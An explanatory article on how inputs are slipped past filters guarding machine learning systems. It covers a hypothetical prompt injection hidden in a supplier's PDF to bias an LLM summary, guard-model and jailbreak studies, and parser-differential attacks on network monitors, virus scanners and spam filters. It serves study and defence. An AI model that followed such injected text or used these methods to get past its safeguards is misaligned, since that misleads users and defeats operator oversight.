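# Evasion of input filters in machine learning systems

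## What an input filter is, and what it takes to evade one

An input filter is a check that decides whether, or in what form, an input reaches a machine learning model, which is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The filter may be a rule that blocks email from certain addresses, a virus scanner, a small trained program that looks for dangerous requests, a tool that strips hidden content from files, or a person who reads documents before the model does. Evading a filter means getting an input past it that it is meant to stop, without having tampered with its training. An attack on the model is an input that makes the model itself misbehave, whether or not a filter is in place. Attackers often need to do both, and published results often do not distinguish between them.

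### From document to summary

A hypothetical company receives a few hundred supplier offers a week, mostly as PDFs, and uses a language model to write short summaries of them for its buyers. Software called an extractor first pulls the text out of each file. A filter then examines the text and either passes the offer on or blocks it, in which case an employee handles it by hand. If the offer passes, the model receives the text together with the company's instruction to summarise it. On busy days, buyers read only the summary.

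One supplier wants a better summary than its offer deserves, so it puts a passage addressed to the model in the file. That passage is the payload, the part of an input that does what the attacker wants once it reaches its target. The technique is prompt injection, which uses text in an input to try to make a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a similar case, in which a job applicant hides text in a CV to win an interview. Microsoft's documentation for its Prompt Shields filter separates attacks that arrive inside documents, emails or web pages from those that a user types in directly. The supplier's attack is of the first kind, because the supplier never talks to the model.

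Google Cloud sells a filter for this position. Its *Model Armor overview* describes a service that scans the text of PDF, Word, PowerPoint and Excel files and can stop a prompt before it reaches the model. Customers can also run the service in a mode that records what it finds but blocks nothing, so the supplier's passage would reach the model even if the service detected it.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

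The company's filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, here harmful and harmless. Most classifiers first compute a score, often between 0 and 1, that rises with the likelihood that the input is harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks any input that scores at or above it. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores two emails at 0.99 and 0.51. The filter treats both as spam if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first if it is 0.95.

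The filter can err by passing a harmful input, called a miss or false negative, or by blocking a harmless one, called a false alarm or false positive. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Where the scores of harmful and harmless inputs overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors. Google Cloud advises customers to use its most sensitive setting with caution, and perhaps only for threats such as prompt injection, where a miss may do more harm than wrongly blocking a document.

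The burden of false alarms also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that 100 documents in a million carry a payload, and that a filter catches 90 of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It blocks about 10,000 harmless documents along with the 90 malicious ones, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked documents carries a payload. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, report from Cisco's detection service that operators have to run their detectors at very low false alarm rates, and that this requirement and the rarity of attacks together make detection worse.

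### The two conditions for success

Call the raw input x. In the example, x is the PDF file as the supplier sent it. The filter reads some version of it, f(x), and computes a score s(f(x)). The model reads a version g(x), which may or may not be the same text. If the threshold is t, the filter passes x when

s(f(x)) < t

and the model then responds to g(x). Evasion has occurred when x is harmful and the inequality holds. The attacker has succeeded in full only if the model also does what the attacker wants with g(x), for instance by writing a summary that flatters the offer.

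*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pipeline for chatbots, with a second filter on the model's output. It counts an attack as successful only if the attack passes both filters and a judge rates the final answer as harmful. Some studies deliberately measure only whether an attack gets past the filter, as *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) does by testing detectors on their own.

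A pipeline can refuse a request because the filter blocked it or because the model declined, so the total number of refusals doesn't show how many requests the filter caught. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They sent 100 harmful requests as pictures of text to a language model that can read images. They tested it with different guard models, which are classifiers or language models, usually small, that screen inputs to a larger model. With a guard that reads images, the pipeline refused all 100 requests, and the guard blocked 99 of them. With a guard that reads only text, the pipeline refused 91, but the guard blocked none of them and the model declined them all.

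The difference between the guards became clear with a second model, which was more willing to answer such requests. Without a guard, 60% of its responses were harmful. The figure was 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 2% with the image-reading guard. The harm from the same evasion may therefore range from none to a great deal, depending on the model behind the guard.

### Where the pipeline can fail

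Sometimes f(x) contains the payload in plain words, but the filter gives it too low a score. A filter that looks for known phrases fails this way whenever an attacker rewords the request, and David C warns against such block-lists because the possible rewordings are infinite. Trained classifiers generalise better, though Swanda and colleagues note that they frequently misjudge kinds of attack absent from their training examples. A filter can also miss the payload when the score is sound but the threshold is badly placed. Better examples or a new threshold can help with all of these failures.

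If the payload is in g(x), the data the model receives, but missing from f(x), the data the filter receives, the filter may receive the same data for the supplier's doctored file as for an honest one. Identical data get identical scores, so the filter must pass both files or block both, wherever the threshold lies. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in text-only guards. Of 100 harmful requests sent as text, one guard blocked all 100 and another blocked 81. Neither blocked any of the same requests sent as images, or any of 200 harmless images.

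Jana and Shmatikov, in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (2012), call this kind of difference between a virus scanner and the computer that opens the file a "semantic gap." In the purchasing department, the gap may be between the extractor and a human reviewer, because a PDF can show people one text and give the model another, as *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) demonstrates.

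A filter may also receive the whole input but be unable to judge it. According to Google Cloud's list of limitations, Model Armor examines each prompt without the earlier conversation and does not decode content in encodings such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The model behind the filter may have the whole conversation and may be able to decode the text. Encoded text is the clearer example, because f(x) and g(x) are the same string and only the model can work out what it means. Missing history could also count as a difference between f and g, so the line between the two cases is not sharp.

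The supplier's passage would do no harm, even after getting past the filter, if the model treated it as just another paragraph to summarise. Developers train models to do this. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist instructions hidden in the data it processes, and reports in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that the training helped significantly but did not make the model immune. The company recommends combining it with defences outside the model.

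### How evading a filter differs from attacking the model

A filter that passes a harmful document has made an error, because its job is to tell harmful from harmless. It is harder to say what error the model has made. David C argues that a language model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, so a model that follows the supplier's passage is treating that text like any other. Where f and g differ, the model need not even follow an instruction. It may faithfully summarise the text the extractor supplied, even though that text differs from the page the buyer would see. The same pattern appears with file scanners. Jana and Shmatikov count an evasion as successful only if the destination program still processes the altered file correctly, so their attacks depend on the protected system working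 properly.

The attacker also learns less from a filter. Someone who types into a chatbot sees the model's answer and can judge how close an attempt came, whereas a filter may return only "passed" or "blocked". Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes the classifiers Google uses to look for malicious instructions in emails and files. When its Gemini assistant finds something suspicious, Google tells the user only that it blocked a security risk or excluded some content, and the sender doesn't see that notice.

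Revealing only whether a message passed protects a filter less than it seems to. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) considered a spammer who wants to change a message as little as possible and can observe only whether the filter stops it. They proved that, for a broad family of classifiers, the spammer can find a passing message with close to the smallest possible change, and that the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of features the filter measures. The proof assumes that the filter stays fixed and that the attacker may query it with any input. A spammer can approximate these conditions by opening an account with the mail provider and sending test messages to it. The supplier has no account inside the purchasing department, though it could perhaps buy the same commercial filter and practise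 on that.

Defenders have an advantage too, because they can change the filter without changing the model. Swanda and colleagues write text-matching rules against newly reported attacks and release them without retraining anything, while they improve their classifiers more slowly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put separate classifiers on the inputs and outputs of an Anthropic model and generated the training examples from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic can respond to a new threat by rewriting the rules and training new classifiers. The guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) of kinds held back from the classifiers' training, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed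 to run the system rose by 23.7%.

A filter that takes its readings from inside the model is not fully separate from it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze filters of this type, each with a threshold meant to give about 1% false alarms, and then updated the underlying models. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The filters still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so only the thresholds were wrong, and resetting them on stored harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back down.

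### When better evasion means less success

To evade a filter, an attacker must alter an input so that it gets past the filter but still works as intended. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) defines the constraints on doing this with real objects such as programs. The attacker can make only certain changes, must preserve what the object does, must keep it plausible to a person who inspects it, and must allow for automatic clean-up along the way. Even under these constraints, the researchers automatically altered Android apps to evade a leading malware classifier, taking a few minutes per app on average.

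A disguise can help a payload pass the filter but make the model less likely to obey it. Suppose that suppliers make 1,000 attempts with undisguised payloads. The filter passes 100, and the model obeys 30 of those. When the suppliers disguise their payloads, 500 of 1,000 attempts pass. But the disguise also makes the request harder for the model to understand, so the model obeys only 20 of them.

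| Invented figures | Undisguised | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Passed by the filter | 100 | 500 |
| Share of passed attempts the model obeys | 30% | 4% |
| Successful attacks | 30 | 20 |

The disguise got five times as many attempts past the filter, but the number that succeeded fell by a third. The overall success rate is the share of attempts that pass the filter multiplied by the share of those that the model obeys, so with 500 passing, the model would have to obey 6% of them for the disguise to break even. An engineer who monitored only the filter would conclude that security had become much worse, even though the summaries showed an improvement.

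Attacks that work equally well on an unfiltered model can differ widely in how often a filter catches them. Xin and colleagues ran two attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and each succeeded 38% of the time when no filter was present. OpenAI's moderation filter caught 86% of the prompts from one and 5% of those from the other. Across their tests, nearly every attack was detectable by at least one filter, and some of the more advanced attacks got through but worked less well overall.

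A model may also obey but answer badly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, so that they could grade the answers the attacks extracted. On mathematics, every attack they tried broke the refusal, but accuracy dropped by as much as 92%. The loss has since shrunk for strong models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that 28 attacks reduced the benchmark performance of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, by an average of 33.1%, and that of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.7%. If the purchasing department upgraded to a model that handled disguised text as easily as plain text, and obeyed 30% of what reached it, the disguise that yields 20 successes in the table would yield 150.

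## Network monitors and file scanners: filters that read data differently from the systems they protect

In the 1990s, security engineers found that filters could read data differently from the systems they protected, which were usually web servers. The filter was a network intrusion detection system, a monitor that receives a copy of the traffic on a network and raises an alarm when it finds a known attack. Some products could also tell a router to block the sender. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) showed how to send a well-known attack past such a monitor without disguising it. The server ended up with exactly the text the monitor was looking for, but the monitor raised no alarm.

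### Why a monitor must predict the receiver

Most monitors of the time searched for fixed strings, such as "phf", the name of a web server script with a known security hole. The search is trivial once the monitor has the whole request, but networks carry data in small units called packets, and a sender may spread one request over many of them. Packets can arrive out of order, so each carries a number that marks its place. The server reassembles the request, and the monitor has to do the same separately.

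To reconstruct the same text as the server, the monitor must determine which packets the server kept, and it has no reliable way to do so. A server normally discards a packet whose checksum (a number computed from the contents to reveal damage) is wrong, and it may discard a good packet if it has run out of memory. A packet can also pass the monitor but never reach the server, because each packet carries a counter that every router lowers by one, and the packet is discarded when the counter runs out. The monitor would need a map of the network to account for this. Ptacek and Newsham call a case ambiguous when the monitor needs additional information, such as this map or the server's operating system, to draw an important conclusion about a packet.

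Systems differ, for example, in how they handle overlapping data, where two packets cover the same positions in a stream but carry different contents. Windows NT 4.0 always kept the data that arrived first, while Linux kept the later data in some arrangements. Solaris 2.6 kept the earlier data when reassembling fragments in IP, the protocol that moves individual packets, but could keep the later data in TCP, the protocol that joins packets into a stream. A monitor configured for Solaris would therefore still need a separate rule for each protocol.

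### Insertion, evasion and denial of service

An insertion attack uses packets that the monitor accepts and the server rejects. In Ptacek and Newsham's example, the server assembles a request for "phf" while the monitor assembles one for "pleasedontdetecttthisforme". The extra letters separate the p, h and f, so the monitor's search for "phf" fails.

An evasion attack uses packets that the server accepts and the monitor rejects. The monitor misses part of the request and may be left with "GET /gin/f", which it doesn't recognize. This sense of "evasion" is narrower than the general one, which also covers insertion. In the notation used for the supplier's document, f(x) is the filter's version and g(x) is the version the protected system receives. Insertion adds data to f(x) that is not in g(x), while evasion in the 1998 sense removes data from f(x) that is still in g(x).

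A monitor is open to insertion if it accepts nearly everything and to evasion if it rejects anything doubtful. Ptacek and Newsham's tests of four commercial products show this trade-off. They sent the phf request to a computer running FreeBSD, a version of Unix, in up to 27 ways and noted whether each product reported an attack. In three tests FreeBSD discarded the data, so a correct monitor would have reported nothing. In another test, the request travelled in the packet that opens a connection, and FreeBSD accepted it.

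| Product | Reported an attack that the server had discarded | Request in the opening packet |
|---|---|---|
| RealSecure | 3 of 3 tests | Detected |
| NetRanger | 1 of 2 tests | Missed |
| SessionWall-3 | 0 of 3 tests | Missed |
| Network Flight Recorder | 3 of 3 tests | Detected |

SessionWall-3, the strictest of the four products, accepted none of the bad data but missed a real attack that the two most permissive ones caught. All four failed every fragmentation test that Ptacek and Newsham ran, including the simplest, so an attacker could get past any of them just by splitting packets into fragments. Ptacek and Newsham warn against treating the number of failures as a score. They could reach NetRanger only over the internet, at an organisation that already used it, and Network Flight Recorder was a toolkit for building monitors rather than a finished product.

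Their third class is denial of service, which disables the monitor. A monitor has to keep track of the connections of every machine it watches, so it runs out of memory or processing time sooner than any of them. For instance, an attacker can flood it with fragments of packets that will never be complete, which it has to store while it waits for the rest. A good firewall fails closed, meaning that it blocks traffic when it stops working. A monitor that only receives a copy of the traffic can't block anything, so it always fails open, meaning that traffic continues unprotected. An attacker who crashes it can then attack the machines without the monitor detecting it.

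If a product blocked senders automatically, an attacker could make it block legitimate traffic by forging an attack that appeared to come from an important machine, such as a server that translates internet names into addresses. The monitor would then cut the network off from that machine.

### The same problem in 2025

Snort and Suricata, two widely used monitors, now let operators assign each machine a rule for handling overlapping data, based on tests that other researchers published in 2005 and 2007. In *Overlapping data in network protocols*, Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests with current systems and found that Windows and Linux had since changed how they reassemble fragments in IPv4, the older version of IP. They tested all nine ways two pieces of data can overlap. Snort, Suricata and a third monitor, Zeek, each only partly matched the operating systems, so insertion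 and evasion attacks still work against all three.

Correcting the rules for overlaps of two pieces would not be enough. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025), a follow-up, examined a TCP set-up in which Snort and Suricata handled all such overlaps the same way as current versions of Windows, Debian and OpenBSD. With three pieces, Snort still matched Windows but differed from Debian and OpenBSD in some cases, and Suricata differed from all three systems in some cases. Keeping a list of machines also becomes unmanageable on a large network where machines share addresses and frequently change them, according to *Analysis of Anomalies in the Internet Traffic Observed at the Campus Network* (2017). The researchers there instead set Snort to treat its targets as Windows machines.

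### Chameleons and werewolves

The term "semantic gap" has a longer history in the monitoring of virtual machines, simulated computers that run inside real ones. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) explains that a monitor outside the virtual machine has to infer from raw bytes what the operating system inside is doing. Jana and Shmatikov found a similar gap in virus scanners, particularly those that run on mail servers and network gateways rather than on the computer that will open the file.

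A scanner first infers the file's type, which determines how to unpack the file and which virus signatures to look for. It then parses the file, for example by extracting the contents of an archive or finding the macros in a Word document. Finally, it compares the contents with those signatures. An error in either of the first two steps can make the scanner miss a virus even if it has a correct signature for it.

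Jana and Shmatikov call attacks on the first step, identifying the file's type, chameleon attacks. The scanner takes the file for one type and the destination computer treats it as another. ClamAV, an open-source scanner, recognised many types by characteristic bytes at fixed positions. It checked for these types in a set order and stopped at the first match. A file could therefore pass as the wrong type if the characteristic bytes of both types fitted into it without conflict, ClamAV checked for the false type first, and the application for the real type tolerated the extra bytes. Jana and Shmatikov found 12 pairs of types in ClamAV that met all three conditions. If an archive passed as another type, ClamAV might treat it as one block of data and never unpack the infected file inside.

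In a werewolf attack, the scanner may identify the file type correctly but misread the file's structure. One test used a TAR archive, a common Unix format, in which the header of a harmless first file gave a false length. Most scanners relied on that length, ignored the header's checksum and failed to find the infected second file. The standard Unix program detected the bad checksum, skipped to the next header and extracted the virus. Of 36 scanners, 35 missed it. Ignoring the checksum had seemed safer because a damaged archive may also contain a virus.

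Both attacks alter only the data that describes a file's type and layout, and leave the virus intact. Jana and Shmatikov used five simple viruses and counted an attack as successful only if the scanner caught the original file and missed the altered one. They found 45 exploits, and each of the 36 scanners was vulnerable to both types of attack. The number of scanners an exploit evaded ranged from one to nearly all 36. Three exploits also got past Gmail's scanner, although the researchers didn't know which scanner Google used.

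Many of the discoveries came from differential testing, which gives the same input to several programs and looks for differences in the results. Jana and Shmatikov's software changed one field in the header of a harmless file and checked whether the intended application still accepted it. If so, the software made the same change to an infected file and submitted that to the scanners. This procedure exposed errors in 21 of the scanners.

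### Why a better parser is not enough

Developers can fix any one of these errors, but Jana and Shmatikov argue that the number of possible errors is practically unlimited. A scanner on a mail server would have to know every program its users might open a file with, reproduce how each one handles damaged files, bugs included, and keep up with every new version. Following the official format isn't enough, because applications accept files that violate it, each in its own way. Even after long efforts at compatibility between OpenOffice and Microsoft Office, 238 of 743 recorded compatibility bugs concerned file processing.

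Even programs that share a parser can handle the same file differently. GNU tar extracted the contents of one malformed archive and printed a warning. File Roller, a graphical program that runs GNU tar, treated the warning as a failure and showed an error message.

The argument is strongest for a scanner that serves many different computers. In an organisation that uses one version of one program, the scanner only has to read files the way that program does. Later research on PDFs tested how much this helps.

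### PDF scanners against Adobe Reader

PDF files can contain JavaScript code. In *Extract Me If You Can*, Carmony, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found it in nearly all the malicious PDFs they collected. Several detectors extract this code and judge whether it is harmful. To find out what the detectors missed, Carmony and colleagues built a reliable extractor from Adobe Reader and compared the detectors with it.

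They recorded what Reader did as it tried to open three groups of files: intact files with JavaScript, intact files without it, and files that Reader could not open. They compared the recordings to find where in the program Reader runs a script, finishes loading a file or stops with an error. They then modified Reader at those points to save each script and quit when it had finished. Most of the analysis was automatic, and adapting it to another version of Reader took a few hours of manual work.

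Carmony and colleagues ran two versions of this reference extractor and four existing tools on 163,306 PDFs from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of scanners. The newer version found JavaScript in 4,704 files, of which 1,443 were malicious. On average, the existing tools missed the JavaScript in 22.47% of those malicious files. One tool, jsunpack-n, missed it in only 11 files, while the other three each missed it in between 423 and 434, or about 30%. The researchers think the developers of jsunpack-n had written it to handle many known tricks.

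Some of the failures were ordinary bugs, such as misreading a comment. Some tools lacked support for newer parts of the format. Other failures occurred because Reader accepts malformed files. For example, PDF files mark the end of each object with a fixed keyword, and Reader accepts a misspelled version of it. One tool, Origami, accepted the misspelling too, but failed when the file also lacked its index of objects. Many of the malicious files already appeared to exploit such differences between the tools and Reader.

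Carmony and colleagues then disguised a malicious PDF in ways that confused parsers, and checked that it still worked in Reader. At first, 30 of 55 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the file. With several disguises combined, none of 57 did, and all four extraction tools also failed. PDFrate, a detector that classifies files by their structure, was harder to fool this way. Its score fell sharply only when the researchers also hid the payload in a harmless tax form, which changed the features PDFrate measures.

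The reference extractor also improved detection. PJScan, a detector that classifies JavaScript, caught 68.34% of malicious files with its own extractor and 96.04% with the one based on the older Reader, while false alarms rose from 0.18% to 0.32%. The comparison slightly favours the reference extractor because the researchers left out files that this version of Reader could not open. This excluded only 12 of the 1,453 malicious files, and counting them all as misses would still leave a detection rate of about 95%. Most of the gain therefore came from reading the input better, since the classifier's method did not change.

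### ZIP files that unpack differently

The ZIP format is much simpler than PDF, but its parsers still disagree. As heise online's *Archive abysses* explains, a ZIP file lists its contents twice, in a header for each file and in a central directory at the end of the archive. Programs traditionally start from the directory. If the headers and the directory disagree, or the archive contains more than one directory, the contents a program finds depend on which information it uses.

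*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used differential testing to compare 50 ZIP parsers in 19 programming languages. It sorted the differences into 14 types, 10 of them new, and provided sample files for each type. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of parsers, 1,221 disagreed on at least one type. In practical tests, the researchers got files past email gateways, altered what an office document appeared to contain, and tampered with signed software packages without breaking the signature check. Gmail paid them a bounty. Current Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are ZIP archives, so a company that scans its suppliers' offers in Word relies on a ZIP parser before any filter receives the text.

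Finding a difference between parsers is not enough for a successful attack. In *Email Smuggling with Differential Fuzzing of MIME Parsers*, Andarzian, Meyers and Poll ran similar tests on MIME, the standard that lets emails carry attachments. A mail server, a filter and a mail program each parse the same message. In slides on the work, Andarzian reports that the tests found many differences, but that few were exploitable and identifying those took a lot of effort. Even an exploitable difference may work against only some recipients. The security journalist Pierluigi Paganini describes a real malicious email whose attachment contained two ZIP structures, one with a harmless decoy and the other with malware. A gateway might check only the decoy, but recipients could reach the malware only by opening the attachment with one of a few programs, such as certain versions of WinRAR.

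The security company OPSWAT reports in *Into the Breach* that a malformed ZIP technique published in early 2026 could bypass 98% of anti-malware engines. That figure measures only whether scanners miss the file, not which programs on the destination computer can unpack it.

### What the remedies cost

Normalisation rewrites the data into a form that can be read only one way, and passes on only the rewritten copy. On a network, the device that does this must sit in the path of the traffic, so everything behind it depends on its speed and reliability. Files are harder to normalise because the normaliser must parse a file before rewriting it, and may make the same errors as a scanner. Jana and Shmatikov consider the method infeasible for all but the simplest formats. Rewriting can also damage legitimate files, for instance by invalidating a digital signature. In *Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing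 Ambiguities in Email Delivery*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (the body that sets internet standards), Chen (2026) warns that rewriting may even create a new problem, and advises mail systems against speculative repairs that change a message's structure.

Using the same parser in the filter and the system it protects removes many differences in how they read data. Two of Jana and Shmatikov's attacks on compressed files failed against ClamAV because its decompression code had the same origins as the standard program's. The modified Adobe Reader takes this approach further, but it is slow. It took 3.93 seconds per file, against 0.05 seconds for PJScan's own extractor, largely because the researchers restored a clean virtual machine after every file in case the file had infected the old one. It extracts only the scripts that run automatically. Because it matches only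 one version of Reader, Carmony and colleagues recommend it for organisations that know which version their staff use.

An application could instead parse the file itself and hand the result to the scanner. Application developers and antivirus companies would have to agree on an interface, and a malicious file might exploit the parser before the scanner examines it. Jana and Shmatikov suggest running the parser with very limited privileges, so that an attacker who took it over could do little damage.

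Scanning on the user's computer works well for archives, because unpacking one puts the infected file on the disk in its final form, and the scanner can check it when the user tries to open it. In Jana and Shmatikov's test, ClamAV caught a virus this way after the user had unpacked a malformed archive. It missed an infected Word document, because Word files are not unpacked onto the disk and ClamAV had to parse the document itself. The organisation also has to install and maintain a scanner on every computer, which central scanning was meant to avoid. A virtual copy of the user's computer could open the file centrally, but it would have to match the real machine exactly and answer prompts such as "repair this file?" as the user would.

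The remaining option is to reject files that allow more than one reading, but this causes false alarms. Jana and Shmatikov cite a finding that up to 68% of Windows program files in circulation break the official format, so a scanner that enforced it would block most legitimate programs. Rejection is better suited to network traffic, since honest senders rarely produce overlapping packets with conflicting contents. The IPv6 standard has banned overlaps since 2017, although Aubard and colleagues still found that monitors and operating systems handle them differently.

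Chen's draft combines rejection with scanning of several readings. A mail system would parse each message strictly by the standard and again in the more tolerant way that mail programs do, then scan every attachment that either method finds. In terms of the earlier notation, if the recipients' programs could produce n different readings g₁(x) to gₙ(x), the filter blocks the message when

max(s(g₁(x)), …, s(gₙ(x))) ≥ t

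Adding a reading can raise this maximum but never lower it, so it can reduce misses but also add false alarms and computing time. An attacker could exploit the extra work to overload the system, so Chen sets hard limits on size and processing time and requires any message that exceeds them to fail closed, usually in quarantine. If the system cannot cover every plausible reading, it must reject, quarantine or clean the message. To limit false alarms, Chen advises operators to only log anomalies at first, and to refuse mail outright only for those that have proved reliable signs of trouble.

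## Spam filters: crossing a learned boundary, and the first taxonomy of attacks

A scanner that reads every file exactly as the recipient's program does can still pass a harmful one, because it also has to decide whether the contents are harmful. Spam filters had this problem in the early 2000s. They learned their rules from examples of past email, and spammers responded by writing messages that those rules classified as harmless.

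### A filter as a sum of word weights

The most popular statistical spam filter of the time was naive Bayes. It starts from messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, counts how often each word appears in either kind, and turns the counts into weights:

weight of a word = log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and P(word | legitimate) is the share of legitimate messages that do. Words more common in spam therefore have positive weights, and words more common in legitimate mail have negative ones. A message's score is the sum of its words' weights, plus a constant that reflects how common spam is. If the score reaches the threshold, the filter blocks the message. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as if they appeared independently of each other, although in real messages they do not.

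Suppose half of all mail is spam, which makes the constant zero, and the threshold is also zero. "Prize" appears in 4% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate messages, so its weight is log 8, or about 2.1. "Agenda" appears in 0.5% of spam and 2% of legitimate messages, so its weight is log ¼, or about −1.4. The filter blocks a message whose only informative word is "prize". Adding "agenda" lowers the score to 0.7, and adding another word with the same weight lowers it to −0.7, so the message passes with its prize offer unchanged.

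In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) call adding words with negative weights to a spam message a good word attack. It works because the filter adds up the weights of the words regardless of whether the words are related. Spammers also disguised incriminating words with odd spellings such as "vi@gra", which removes a positive weight instead of adding negative ones.

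Lowd and Meek also tested a maximum entropy filter, a type more popular among researchers. Like naive Bayes, it has weights and a threshold, but its training chooses all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible, whereas naive Bayes calculates each weight separately.

### How many words it takes

Lowd and Meek trained the filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, which Hotmail users had volunteered to label. They tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May. Each filter had just under 290,000 features, which were words and other strings from the messages along with properties of the headers. Lowd and Meek set the threshold so that each filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. No mail provider would accept that rate, but some of the false alarms came from users who had labelled messages wrongly. When the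 researchers briefly tried 5%, the filters became easier to attack, because with a higher threshold each spam message needs a smaller change in score to get through.

To compare the two filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of all blocked spam through. The average negative weight in the naive Bayes filter was −0.0243, so a spammer adding words of that weight would need 42 of them (1 / 0.0243 ≈ 41.2). In the maximum entropy filter, the average was −0.0229, and the spammer would need 44 words.

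The filters look similar on average, but the most negative weight was −0.1329 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.6346 in the maximum entropy filter. Eight words with the naive Bayes filter's most negative weight would get half the blocked spam past it, while the maximum entropy filter would take only two words with its own most negative weight. The danger therefore depends on how easily a spammer can find such words.

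A passive attacker has to guess which words the filter associates with legitimate mail, without feedback from the filter. Random words from an English dictionary backfired because, on average, they had positive weights, which count toward spam. Adding 132 of them would have doubled the median spam message's distance from the naive Bayes threshold. Spam already made up most email, and much of it contained random words, so a random word was more likely to indicate spam than legitimate mail. Common English words did better, but a spammer would have needed between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the words.

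The best guesses were words that are frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam, which anyone can find by comparing public collections of both. With words from 1987 Reuters news articles, a spammer needed 112 words to get half the blocked spam past naive Bayes. With words from Usenet discussions, the spammer needed 149 to do the same against the maximum entropy filter. But the Reuters list was the worst of the four against maximum entropy, at 735 words, and the Usenet list was the worst against naive Bayes, at 257. Lowd and Meek's headline figure of 150 words or fewer therefore holds only if the spammer happens to choose the right source for the filter.

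In an active attack, the spammer has an account behind the filter and can check which test messages arrive. If the filter barely blocks a message, any single added word that gets it through must have a negative weight. With more test messages, the spammer can also find which of these good words are strongest.

| Words needed to free half the blocked spam (test messages sent) | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
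|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best word list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Feedback, any good words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Feedback, strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it was much easier to defeat with feedback. Lowd and Meek trained another version with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attacks on this version needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty would have made it less accurate on ordinary mail.

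Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 would be reasonable to get 10 million emails past a filter, while 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

### Retraining, and planning for the attacker's reply

The only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. Once spammers overuse a good word, it appears in more spam, and retraining raises its weight. Lowd and Meek padded spam with up to 100 words from the lists that the active attacks had produced. Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% or 87% less spam when it was padded, depending on the list, and maximum entropy blocked more than 99% less. They then added padded messages to the training data, duplicating them to give them extra weight. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much padded spam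 as they had unpadded spam, and usually slightly more.

This is encouraging, but the experiment covers a single round, in which the spammer did not query the retrained filter for new words. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that a defender can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

They expected two alternatives to work less well. A filter could look for strings of unrelated words, but a spammer can copy whole paragraphs rich in good words from the internet. A filter could also give deliberately inconsistent answers to confuse an attacker who is testing it, but the attacker can repeat each test and average the results, and the inconsistency makes the filter misclassify more legitimate mail.

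A defender can try to predict the next attack instead of waiting for it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game in which the spammer incurs a penalty for every change to a message, the defender incurs one for every feature it measures, and each knows the other's penalties. The defender starts with a naive Bayes filter, calculates how the spammer could get each message past it with the smallest penalty, and adjusts the filter to account for those changes. The new filter considers both that a message scoring just below the old threshold might be legitimate and that it might be spam changed just enough to get through. In the paper's spam experiments, it greatly outperformed a filter trained in the standard way.

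The calculation relies on the spammer responding optimally to the old filter. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues point out in *The security of machine learning* (2010) that if the spammer changes nothing, the adjusted filter misjudges some messages that the original got right. Lowd and Meek object that a real spammer has neither complete knowledge of the filter nor a perfect strategy, and may find out about the adjustment.

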